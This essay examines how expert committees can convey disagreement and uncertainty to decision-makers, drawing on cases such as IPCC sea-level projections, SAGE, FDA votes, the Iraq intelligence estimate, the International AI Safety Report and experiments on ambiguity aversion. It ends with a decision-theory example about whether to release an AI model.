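A letter in *Science* disputed this account, accusing Oppenheimer and colleagues of "several misleading statements", including the claim that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk (India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008)). Others called it courageous to withhold a likelihood that the science could not support. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, later concluded that it had become harder for IPCC authors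 to agree on a range of possible futures for West Antarctica, partly because of new observations and partly because of how the IPCC selected authors and divided them into writing groups.

The panel was probably right not to invent a likelihood. Its mistake was to print a total that left out the danger it understood least, because people copy tables without the surrounding text. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how this happens. Some regional planners noticed the 2007 warning, and British scientists added a separate high-end scenario for contingency planning. In 2013 the panel put a fuller caveat directly under the table, but it still had little effect. Of five regional assessments that used the 2013 figures without an IPCC author's help, four wrongly treated the "likely" range as 90% certain,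 when the panel meant about two-thirds. Four made some allowance for extra Antarctic ice, but only one gave the caveat as a reason.

The 2021 report shows two ranges in the same figure. The narrower one covers processes understood with medium confidence, and the wider one includes rapid ice loss, which was understood with low confidence. Each range encloses the estimates from several methods instead of averaging them, so it widens when the methods disagree.

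The chapter also describes a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", in which several ice processes together add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 under high emissions. According to NASA, Robert Kopp considers this the panel's most effective approach so far, though he helped to write the chapter. RealClimate (2021) quotes the summary as saying that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out". That phrase is useless alone, but here it comes with an amount, a date and a physical cause, so port managers can check whether their sea wall would be adequate.

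"Low-likelihood" is a less suitable term. When the IPCC applies it to the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, it means values outside a range that it considers at least 90% likely to contain the true value. Nobody has a comparable probability for the ice storyline, and a reader could easily mistake "low" for a measurement.

### Consensus in the Covid-19 pandemic

The British government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 to give ministers a consensus view across disciplines. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) maintains that people misunderstood the word "consensus". SAGE had to summarise the state of knowledge and explain how certain it was, which "does not require the suppression of dissent". Many participants told the Inquiry that their debates had been robust.

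*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the Inquiry's report on political decision-making, praised the scientists but found weaknesses in who took part. SAGE had no systematic way of choosing a varied group when it first met. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, acknowledged a tendency to appoint people who were already known. Leon Danon, a member of the modelling subgroup, said that modellers from two London institutions had dominated it, and that this made its advice less robust than it could have been. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural subgroup, said that nobody had time for a proper search, and that only people who could get away from their jobs could contribute much.

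A consensus among such a group can be sincere but narrow. Hulme cites three conditions, proposed by the philosopher Boaz Miller, for treating agreement as a sign of knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence converge, and the experts come from varied backgrounds. SAGE had most trouble meeting the third. The BBC reported that key advisers later admitted they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, and that Vallance said scientists had been "wrong" to think restrictions short of a lockdown could produce a manageable wave. A more varied group might or might not have caught these errors.

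Hallett recommends a public register of experts, with regular open calls for applications, so that officials have more people to choose from in the next emergency. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that inviting every possible group would leave less time to challenge the science, and Hallett accepts the need for balance.

Disagreement can also get lost before advice reaches ministers. Officials attended SAGE as observers and reported the debate back to their departments. Hallett considers this useful but wants decision-makers to rely on the formal minutes and papers as the authoritative statement of the advice. That is sensible, provided the minutes record the disagreements. In Wales, the public health agency's advice normally reached ministers only through the chief medical officer. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, told the Inquiry he could not rule out that hearing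 the agency's view more directly in early 2020 would have changed what his government did.

### Votes at the Food and Drug Administration

The political scientist David Guston has proposed that scientific bodies should vote, because a vote reveals disagreements that a consensus text hides. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had its advisory committees vote. These panels of outside experts discuss a drug in public, vote simultaneously so that members can't copy each other, and then explain their votes. The FDA does not have to follow the result.

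The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes. Daval, Teng and colleagues, in a 2023 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 298 votes on drugs between 2010 and 2021 and found that the agency departed from 36 of them, or 12%. It approved new drugs after 97% of favourable votes, but refused them after only 67% of unfavourable ones. An earlier study, of meetings from 2008 to 2015, found disagreement in 22% of cases, and in most of those the agency was stricter than the panel. The two results are hard to reconcile. Part of the reason may be that the FDA often turns a drug down and then approves it a few years later, so the measured rate of disagreement depends on how long researchers track decisions after the vote.

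A vote gives the regulator a clear answer, but only to the question it asked. In November 2020 an FDA panel considered Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab. One of two large trials appeared to show a benefit and the other did not. The FDA asked whether it was reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

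The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through a procedure called accelerated approval. It argued that aducanumab cleared amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. The panel had not voted on that argument, and an FDA official had told the meeting that the agency was not using plaques as a substitute for clinical benefit. The FDA had applied a different legal standard, so it could say that it had not contradicted the vote. Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the 2023 study. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, citing commercial reasons.

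A second vote on the plaque argument would have made the FDA's reasoning much easier to judge. A bare count also leaves out how strongly members hold their views. A six-to-five vote may mean that everyone was nearly indifferent, or that two camps were each certain the other was wrong.

The future of these votes is unclear. FDA panels on human drugs met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021, according to Daval and colleagues. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from panels that examine and vote on individual drugs. He thought them unnecessary now that the FDA was publishing its rejection letters. Those letters give the agency's reasons, but they come after the decision and contain no independent opinion.

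### Minority statements: the Iraq estimate

A minority statement records the dissenters' reasoning in their own words, which a vote leaves out. Hulme notes that IPCC procedures allow such statements when governments approve a summary, but that members rarely use the option. Supporters think a committee gains authority by publishing credible dissent, because doing so shows that it treated everyone fairly. But where people expect science to be unanimous, an opponent can discredit a whole report just by pointing to the dissent.

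American intelligence agencies routinely print dissents in their joint estimates. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons contained several. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear programme. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. Air Force intelligence, which knew the most about drones, doubted that Iraq was building small ones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

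Days later, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war, the CIA published an unclassified version. It stated that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, which concealed the State Department's dissent. It mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the people who knew most about centrifuges. It omitted the Air Force's objection. It also dropped phrases such as "we judge", which made opinions look like facts.

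In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the estimate's main judgments were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. It also concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their views to the public by removing the caveats from the public version. Even in the classified version, the State Department's doubts about reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa were easy to miss, because they appeared some 60 pages from the passage on those reports.

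The dissenters were right about the tubes, which were for rockets. But a minority statement can't reveal an error that nobody on the committee has noticed. The judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons was also wrong, and no agency had dissented from it.

### Plural and conditional advice

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, has argued since at least 2010 that experts should stop giving a single answer when the evidence supports several. He wants them to report what follows from each reasonable set of assumptions, and to state the assumptions and value judgments behind each conclusion. Project Syndicate's *Risky Advice* makes the same case after the Fukushima nuclear accident, arguing that experts who believe politicians want one "definitive" interpretation tend to understate what they do not know.

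If the port's engineers gave the council a separate figure for each theory of where the gas goes, the council would know what the dispute was about and which precautions depended on the answer.

California has used a version of this for its coast. In 2017 its scientists published several levels of sea-level rise with a probability for each, plus an extreme scenario with no probability, based on a global rise of 2.5 metres by 2100. In guidance the following year, the state told planners to use the level that the sea had a 17% chance of exceeding where they could tolerate some risk, and the extreme scenario where they could tolerate almost none. New Jersey's officials chose different cutoffs. In both states, scientists described the possibilities and public authorities decided how cautious to be. After the IPCC's 2021 report, the US government lowered its own top scenario from 2.5 to 2.0 metres,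 so a planner who had built for the old extreme may have spent more than necessary.

The usual objection to giving a politician three answers is that he or she will pick the convenient one. On 31 October 2020, British officials presented several research groups' scenarios for the coming winter as the government announced a second lockdown in England. Newspapers seized on one that showed deaths peaking at about 4,000 a day. That scenario was already some weeks old, and actual deaths were well below those it projected. The UK Statistics Authority afterwards called on the government to promptly publish the data and assumptions behind such figures.

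Stirling answers that politicians already choose among expert opinions, and that conditional advice makes them accountable for the choice. A minister who approves the tankers would have to defend the assumption that gas disperses. This works only if people who pass on the numbers also pass on the assumptions, which did not happen in October 2020. The advice must also indicate how much support each answer has, because two answers printed side by side look equally credible even if eight of nine experts reject one.

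Conditional advice can take a lot of work. Vallance told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the government's questions were often too detailed for the evidence, and that requests to model very specific scenarios and policies overwhelmed the modelling subgroup. A committee should therefore give conditional advice only for the few assumptions that would change the decision.

### A citizen board: Cambridge, 1976

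None of these formats settles what to do when experts remain divided. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave residents part of the job of deciding such a case. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderately hazardous work with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Its biologists disagreed in public. Some thought the work was safe under new federal guidelines, while others feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease.

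The city council held two hearings that summer. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked the scientists to guarantee that there was no risk, which none could honestly do. The council then imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended, and appointed a review board of eight residents. They included a physician, a structural engineer and a nun who worked at a local hospital, but nobody who did research on recombinant DNA.

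Over several months, the board heard witnesses from both sides, visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which the scientists questioned each other. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research if laboratories met stricter conditions than the federal ones. For example, they would have to test their bacteria for resistance to antibiotics and check whether the organisms were surviving in the people who worked with them. The council made the conditions law the following month.

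Although the residents could not resolve the scientific dispute, they could decide how much unresolved risk the city should accept and what it should demand in return. Conditional approval also gave each side something it would not have gotten from a simple yes or no.

Half a year is a long time to wait for advice, however, and such a board can examine only what politicians refer to it. The Cambridge council had asked about public health, so the board set aside wider objections to genetic engineering that mattered a great deal to some opponents. No epidemic followed, but this is weak evidence that the board judged the risk well, because there would almost certainly have been none even if it had approved the laboratory without conditions.

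### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned a regular scientific report on advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from over 100 experts. The writers have full discretion over the text, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for it. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations give technical feedback, which the writers incorporate "where appropriate". According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government, whereas governments endorse an IPCC summary.

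This arrangement prevents any one government from vetoing a sentence it dislikes, and avoids the pressure to find wording that everyone can sign. It also prevents readers from inferring agreement from the list of names. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, both think extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also senior advisers, have warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The disclaimer covers all four without indicating where they differ.

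Bengio and colleagues tend to describe several possibilities when the future is in dispute. On progress to 2030, for instance, they find it plausible that AI's capabilities will level off because data or energy runs short, keep improving at the present rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up its own development. They drew on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to make these possibilities more specific. They give plural advice and state the main assumptions, but they do not report how many contributors expect each outcome.

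The first full edition, in January 2025, came closer to describing a split. It reported broad agreement that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, and three opinions about the next several years: that loss of control was implausible, that it was likely, and that it was only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. A minister could learn from this where the experts stopped agreeing, but not how many held each opinion.

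Only the interim edition, in May 2024, is known to have printed a named dissent, under the heading "Differing views". Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative on the expert panel, thought the language could make it seem that humanity's prospects were bleak whatever anyone did, and that this might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He objected to the tone, so his dissent revealed little about how the experts disagreed on the risks themselves. The 2026 edition's table of contents has no such heading.

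Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, praises the series as the best available synthesis of evidence but points out that forming a consensus is a separate task, which no body was doing when he wrote. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to take it on and to learn from the IPCC. He does not expect AI researchers to agree on everything and would give debate and uncertainty a central place. The sea-level episode is a good reason to do so. A text that every AI researcher could sign would probably contain very little about the likelihood of catastrophe.

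### What a split report should contain

The port's committee could give the council most of what it needs in one paragraph:

> All nine of us agree that the tankers would add some risk, and that in a wind any leaking gas would disperse harmlessly. We disagree about still nights. Seven of us, relying on computer models of the harbour, expect the gas to stay over the water, and put the added risk of a catastrophic fire at about 1 in a million a year. Two of us, relying on a leak at a similar port, expect the gas to drift into the town, and put the risk at about 1 in 100. Releasing a harmless tracer gas on ten still nights would test this. If it reached the town, five of the seven would raise their estimates above 1 in 1,000. If it never did, both dissenters would lower theirs below 1 in 10,000.

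The paragraph begins with what everyone accepts because a council that hears only the two estimates may conclude that the engineers agree on nothing. It then states the physical question they disagree on. If the two dissenters had accepted the majority's figure but thought the town should not bear even that much risk, the committee would have had to report a difference of values, which a tracer gas test could not settle.

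A seven-to-two count is useful only if the engineers judged independently. In *Expert Disagreement* (2017), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman points out that experts often believe something because other experts do, in which case counting them adds little. The committee should therefore say if five of the seven used the same computer model. It should also say which engineers have relevant expertise, as the CIA failed to do with the tubes. Two gas-dispersion specialists who disagree with seven structural engineers may deserve more weight than two votes out of nine.

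When each side gives its reasons, it should also answer the best argument against its position. Sandman used to ask his clients' experts for their opponents' best arguments, and surprisingly often they thought the question was unfair. A committee can avoid this problem by having each side draft the other's case and then correct the draft of its own.

Finally, the committee has to ask its members what evidence would change their minds, and by how much, before anyone collects it. Otherwise both sides may claim that the result supports them. Sometimes members will answer that no feasible test would move them very far, as the AI sceptics and their opponents did when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them. The committee should tell the council this too, because the council would then gain little by waiting for more research before it decides.

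## How decision-makers react to uncertain and split advice

A committee that reports its disagreement honestly can't be sure how the council will react. If council members hear that seven engineers put the added risk of a fire at 1 in a million and two put it at 1 in 100, they might ask for more tests, or they might decide that engineers' advice about gas is unreliable. Researchers have studied such reactions in experiments, mostly with students and members of the public but sometimes with people who handle uncertain advice for a living.

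### Conflict and imprecision

Two advisers can leave a decision-maker uncertain by giving either *imprecise* or *conflicting* advice. Their advice is imprecise if both put the chance of a flood somewhere between 0.5% and 2%, and conflicting if one says 0.5% and the other says 2%.

In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) reported three studies in which people generally preferred imprecise advice from two equally believable sources to conflicting advice from the same two. People also found conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes listeners suspicious of the sources. Listeners must also disagree with at least one adviser when the two give different answers, but can agree with both when they give the same range.

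People clearly preferred vague advice to conflicting advice when the possible outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. When a bad outcome was very likely, they preferred conflicting advice, perhaps because one of the two advisers then offered some hope. Advice about catastrophes concerns bad outcomes, so a council may not mind conflict much more than vagueness. The loss of credibility is a greater worry, because it occurred whether the outcome was good or bad.

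Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested 80 people who worked for American insurance companies, about two-thirds of them actuaries. Each imagined insuring 1,000 homes against fires, floods and hurricanes, at a cost of $100,000 for every damaged home. Two modelling firms estimated the yearly chance of damage to a home. The insurers priced all three hazards but saw a different kind of advice for each. These are the average premiums for one year, before administrative costs (geometric means):

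| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both firms say 0.5–2% | One firm says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

The insurers charged 25% more for the shared range than for the agreed 1%, and 30% more for the conflict. Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not. Conflict raised the premium more than the shared range did for floods and hurricanes, though chance could easily explain those differences. For fire it raised the premium less, and that difference was just significant. These results are therefore little evidence that insurers charge more for conflict than for a shared range.

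Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers dislike uncertainty about the odds, but their figures probably overstate this. An insurer who gives equal weight to 0.5% and 2% gets a 1.25% chance of damage and an expected loss of $1,250 per home. That is 25% more than the $1,000 for an agreed 1%, even without any dislike of uncertainty. The researchers checked for this, but used an expected loss of $1,125, which looks like an arithmetic error. With the right figure, the insurers' average markup over the expected loss is $857 for the shared range and $632 for the agreed 1%. The insurers still show some extra caution, but the gap is about a third smaller than reported.

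The insurers also gave their opinions of the two firms. For fires, all 26 who saw the firms agree on 1% judged them competent, compared with 15 of the 25 who saw them conflict. For hurricanes, conflict made almost no difference to the firms' reputation, and about half of the insurers who saw two firms agree on exactly 1% found something unusual about the estimates. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires and much less on hurricanes. They seem to have blamed experts for disagreeing only where they thought experts ought to know the answer. An adviser on an unprecedented danger can therefore protect the experts' credibility by explaining early why nobody has the data to settle the question.

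Some studies may find a much stronger dislike of conflict because of how they ask the question. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one, and it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from conflicting sources or from a vague range. But when they chose directly between a conflicting and a vague version of the same lottery, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. A council faces the first kind of choice, because it receives one report and compares having the tankers with not having them. A committee that reports its split as a range because it fears the council's reaction may therefore gain very little, and it hides what the experts disagree about.

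Baillon et al. (2012) found that people give extra weight to sources who express certainty. A minister who hears "no risk at all" from one scientist and "between 1% and 10%" from another may lean towards the first just because that scientist sounds surer. If a committee member says there is no risk at all, the committee should ask her how she could know that, and publish her answer.

### Climate negotiators

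The United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015 gave researchers rare access to policymakers. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested 80 of them from 49 countries, 43 of whom were negotiators. The rest included campaigners and academics. Each participant could win €50 by betting on the colour of a ball, though only one in 50 would play for real money. One urn always held 50 red and 50 black balls. The participants compared it with three others, and Berger and Bosetti later repeated the test with 189 students:

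| The other urn | Policymakers who preferred the 50–50 urn | Students who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion | 58% | 70% |
| One expert says all the balls are red, another says all are black | 51% | 62% |
| A coin toss decides whether all the balls are red or all are black | 30% | 17% |

Most policymakers avoided unknown odds, as did most people in earlier versions of Ellsberg's experiment. The coin toss gave the same odds as the 50–50 urn, but in two steps, as with the experts. If policymakers had avoided the experts' urn only because the two steps confused them, they would have avoided the coin toss as often. Some did, but Berger and Bosetti conclude, much as Ellsberg did, that people who dislike unknown odds are not necessarily miscalculating them.

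Slightly fewer policymakers avoided the urn that experts disagreed about than avoided the urn with unknown contents, but they never had to choose between the two. Real experts also rarely hold opposite certainties about something so easy to check. A council that is averse to ambiguity favours the option with better-known odds, which is often the status quo. A vague or disputed estimate may therefore count against the tankers even if the average risk is low.

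In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues studied how policymakers at the same conference responded to new evidence. They asked 217 people, including eight heads of delegations, how likely global warming by 2100 was to fall into each of four ranges, from below 2°C to above 4°C. They then showed these people forecasts from 30 climate models for one emissions path, and asked the question again, this time assuming the world would follow that path.

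About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% did not move. On average, the policymakers' second answers were still closer to their first answers than to the forecasts. Business students who had prepared for a mock climate negotiation started with similar beliefs but ended up closer to the forecasts.

Each policymaker saw one of three charts. The simplest showed the average forecast and a box containing the middle 90%. Another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the most detailed had a dot for all 30 models. Policymakers who saw every model moved closer to the forecasts, although policymakers overall rated the three charts as equally credible. The choice of chart had no significant effect on the students. This modestly supports publishing every expert's estimate alongside any average, though a spread of climate models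 differs somewhat from an open dispute between people.

Thirty models can share an error, and a reader who allows for this should spread the probabilities more widely than the models do. Bosetti and colleagues are therefore too strict in considering it rational for anyone who is not a climate scientist, and has no private information about the models, to adopt the forecasts as they stand. People may also have had other reasons for not fully adopting them. The negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than the other policymakers did, perhaps because they were reluctant to contradict their countries' positions, and some people may not have accepted the assumed emissions. An adviser should still expect a good chart to move experienced people only part of the way toward the forecasts, and shouldn't assume that they are fluent in probability, since only 18% of the policymakers gave first answers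 that added up to 100%.

### Numbers and words for security officials

American intelligence agencies have often avoided numerical probabilities for fear of implying too much rigour. If that fear is right, officials who see numbers should be more willing to act and less interested in gathering more information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, mostly military officers at roughly the rank of colonel. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, while others read that there was a 65% chance. They rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information on separate seven-point scales.

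Numbers either made the officials more cautious or had little effect. In a group of 199 who read only the hostage scenario, average support for the rescue was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers. Support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. The other 208 officials read three scenarios with varying odds. Numbers significantly reduced their support only in the same version of the hostage rescue, and hardly changed it across all the scenarios. Numbers reduced support more consistently among members of the public, by about half a point overall.

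The officials may have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%, in which case the number was worse than they had assumed. The experiment would then show more about how words let readers imagine better odds than the analysts meant, and less about the effect of numbers themselves. Such misreadings would also be a reason to use numbers.

Numbers did some harm when people had to produce the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked participants questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and had them answer in either words or percentages. Those who used percentages were more overconfident, especially if they were already poor at judging probabilities. Training may help, and *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of it significantly improved their performance.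 An adviser can easily fit that into the briefing before an elicitation.

### The bin Laden raid

In the spring of 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send troops into a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA had traced a courier who once worked for Osama bin Laden to the compound. A tall man sometimes walked in the yard, but nobody had identified that man. The most confident officials put the chance that he was bin Laden at about 95%. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014).

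Morell told the president that the officials had the same information but different experiences. Those who hunted terrorists had had a string of successes, while he remembered the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. He said the circumstantial case for those weapons had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in the compound.

Obama decided that the odds of bin Laden being in the compound were about even. He ordered the raid, and American commandos found and killed bin Laden. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation" on television, and complained to the journalist Mark Bowden that the probabilities had disguised the uncertainty instead of helping him.

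If Obama had given equal weight to the estimates he heard, 40%, 60% and 95%, he would have reached 65% rather than 50%. Someone who treats every disagreement as even odds would also say 50% after hearing 5%, 20% and 40%, which would be wrong because all three estimates are lower. The error may not have mattered in 2011, since Obama approved the raid anyway, but it could have changed the decision if the odds had been slightly worse or the mission more dangerous.

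Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argued in a 2015 article on the case that advisers can always condense a range of probabilities into one figure, weighting each estimate by its credibility. They also wanted advisers to use "confidence" to tell the president how much the figure might change if the agencies gathered more information.

Suppose the advisers had said 65%, and had expected that another month of surveillance would probably either raise this to 95% or cut it to 20%. The president would then have had a good reason to wait, to weigh against the risk that news of the operation would leak. If they had expected the estimate to stay near 65%, he would have gained little by waiting. The phrase "moderate confidence" doesn't distinguish between these situations.

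This advice is consistent with Granger Morgan's warning against averaging experts who hold different theories. The warning applies to the port engineers, because an average of their estimates would conceal a rival theory that called for a different plan. The analysts were all judging one fact from the same evidence, so averaging their estimates concealed no such theory. The president needed the single figure, the separate estimates and Morell's explanation of why they differed.

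The success of the raid is only weak evidence about anyone's judgment, so it doesn't prove that the most confident officials were right to be so sure. Bin Laden's presence favours an estimate of 95% over one of 40% by a little more than two to one.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Advisers also worry that the public will stop believing them if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on this in 2020, with 5,780 participants. They showed people facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. One experiment ran on the BBC News website, and another was a preregistered replication with a national sample. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of that fall, and numerical ranges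 caused little or none.

In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that messages about disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, while messages that gave error ranges or probabilities had positive effects or none. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues have studied how the public explains expert disputes, which people may attribute to incompetence, bias or the complexity of the world. Only the last explanation does not damage the experts' reputation. If a committee publishes a split without giving the reason, readers have to choose among these explanations themselves.

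The experiments measure trust soon after people read a short message, so they can't show the damage to trust that false reassurance may cause later. With BSE, that damage came years after ministers had reassured the public.

### From students to legislators

Several of these studies gave officials and other people the same test. In the urn experiment, both students and policymakers tended to avoid unknown odds, though students did so more often. In the security experiment, the public reacted in the same direction as the officials. The climate charts are the exception, because the format mattered to the officials but appeared not to matter to the business students. Results from students and the public are therefore a fair guide to the direction in which officials will react, but a poor guide to how strongly, or to which chart will work best.

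The evidence on officials covers ambiguity aversion, the slow response to forecasts and the effect of using numbers instead of words. The evidence on credibility comes mainly from insurers and other participants, and the evidence on public trust comes from members of the public. None of these experiments involved a legislature. Participants answered alone, did not have to face voters or persuade colleagues, and could not question the experts.

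The experiments also did not use very small risks. The security officials read about probabilities of 50% to 80%. The insurers saw smaller probabilities, but the estimates from their two firms differed only by a factor of four. The port's engineers differ by a factor of ten thousand, and this research doesn't show how a council would respond to a split that wide.

Before the meeting, the port's adviser could show the draft to a few council members or their aides and ask them how big they think the risk is and why the engineers disagree. If they reply that the engineers must be incompetent, she still has time to rewrite the explanation.

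## Deciding without an agreed probability

A board that fully understands why its experts disagree still has to choose. Suppose a company has built a new AI model, and its board can release it to everyone, release a restricted version to vetted customers, or hold it back. Full release would bring benefits worth $100 million, restricted release $60 million, and holding back nothing. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Experts A, B and C put the added risk of catastrophe from full release at 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, respectively. All three agree that restricting the release would cut that added risk to a tenth.

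### Expected value

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected value*, which here is the benefit minus the harm from a catastrophe times the probability the option adds. If full release adds a probability of *p*, its expected value is 100 − 1,000,000*p*. Restricted release has an expected value of 60 − 100,000*p*, and holding back has an expected value of 0.

| Added risk of full release | Full | Restricted | Hold back | Best option |
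|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 in a million | 99 | 59.9 | 0 | Full |
| B: 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 | Restricted |
| C: 1 in 100 | −9,900 | −940 | 0 | Hold back |
| Arithmetic mean: about 1 in 300 | −3,267 | −277 | 0 | Hold back |
| Geometric mean: 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 | Restricted |

Each option is best on one expert's figure. Averaging doesn't settle the matter, because the two means lead to different choices.

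### Break-even probabilities

The board can instead work out how high the risk would have to be before its choice changed. The *break-even probability* is the one at which two options are equally good. For full and restricted release,

100 − 1,000,000*p* = 60 − 100,000*p*

so 900,000*p* = 40, and *p* is about 4.4 in 100,000. For restriction and holding back, 100,000*p* = 60, so *p* is 6 in 10,000. Full release is best below the lower value, holding back is best above the higher one, and restriction is best in between.

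The adviser then only needs to say whether the risk is above or below each of these values, and how confident she is. She may not know whether the true figure is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 10,000, but restriction is the best choice in either case.

An obvious objection is that somebody made up the benefits and losses. The board can test how much this matters by changing them:

| Assumption | Full or restricted: break-even per 100,000 | Restricted or hold back: break-even per 100,000 |
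|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4.4 | 60 |
| A catastrophe costs ten times as much | 0.44 | 6 |
| Restricted release brings 90 instead of 60 | 1.1 | 90 |
| Restriction only halves the added risk | 8 | 12 |

On the same scale, A's estimate is 0.1, B's is 10 and C's is 1,000. In every row, full release is the better choice under A's estimate and holding back is better under C's. Under B's estimate, holding back is better if the loss from a catastrophe is ten times as large. A board that leans towards B therefore needs to think harder about the size of the loss, while a board undecided between A and C would do better to study the probability.

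The decision also depends on whose losses the board counts. If the company would go bankrupt after losing $50 billion, its owners can lose only that much of the $1 trillion, and other people bear the rest. For the owners alone, the break-even values are about 9 in 10,000 and 1.2 in 100. At those values, B's estimate favours full release and even C's favours restriction. The owners could agree with the public about every probability and still want to release a model that the public would want held back.

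### How sure the adviser has to be

Suppose the adviser thinks C is probably wrong and the risk is below 6 in 10,000. If the board gives C's estimate a weight of *w* and splits the rest equally between A and B, the average risk is

0.01*w* + 0.0000505(1 − *w*)

where 0.0000505 is the mean of A's and B's estimates. This average passes 6 in 10,000 when *w* is about 5.5%. A board that is 94% sure C is wrong should therefore still hold the model back if it wants the highest expected value. Full release is even harder to justify. The board would have to give C less than about 0.4%, even if it gave all the remaining weight to A.

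As with the engineer's calculation for the dam, the best choice depends heavily on how high the risk would be if the adviser were wrong. If she is 90% sure that B is right, restriction is best when the risk if B is wrong is 1 in 1,000, but holding back is best when that risk is 1 in 100.

This gives a single alarmed expert a great deal of influence, which grows with the probability the expert claims. If C had said 1 in 10, giving that estimate a weight of about half a percent would have been enough to stop the release. The board therefore has to examine C's reasons.

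### Rules that need no weights

Some theorists have looked for rules that work when nobody can say how much weight each expert deserves. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) sets out the best-known one, *maximin expected utility*. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value (strictly, its expected utility) under every probability in a set, then picks the option whose lowest result is highest. Here C's estimate gives the lowest result for each option: −9,900 for full release, −940 for restriction and 0 for holding back. Under this rule, the decision-maker would hold back.

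Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if following this rule. The most distinctive condition concerns hedging. If someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black when a ball is drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of the two, they should be at least as happy to let a coin toss choose the colour. The coin gives them an even chance of winning whatever the mix.

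Maximin expected utility is less extreme than planning for the worst outcome. If every expert put the risk at one in a trillion, a board using maximin expected utility would release the model, while a board planning for the worst outcome would still hold it back.

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested *minimax regret*, which counts missed benefits as well as losses. For each expert, an option's regret is how far its expected value would fall short of the best option's if that expert were right. The board picks the option whose largest regret across the experts is smallest.

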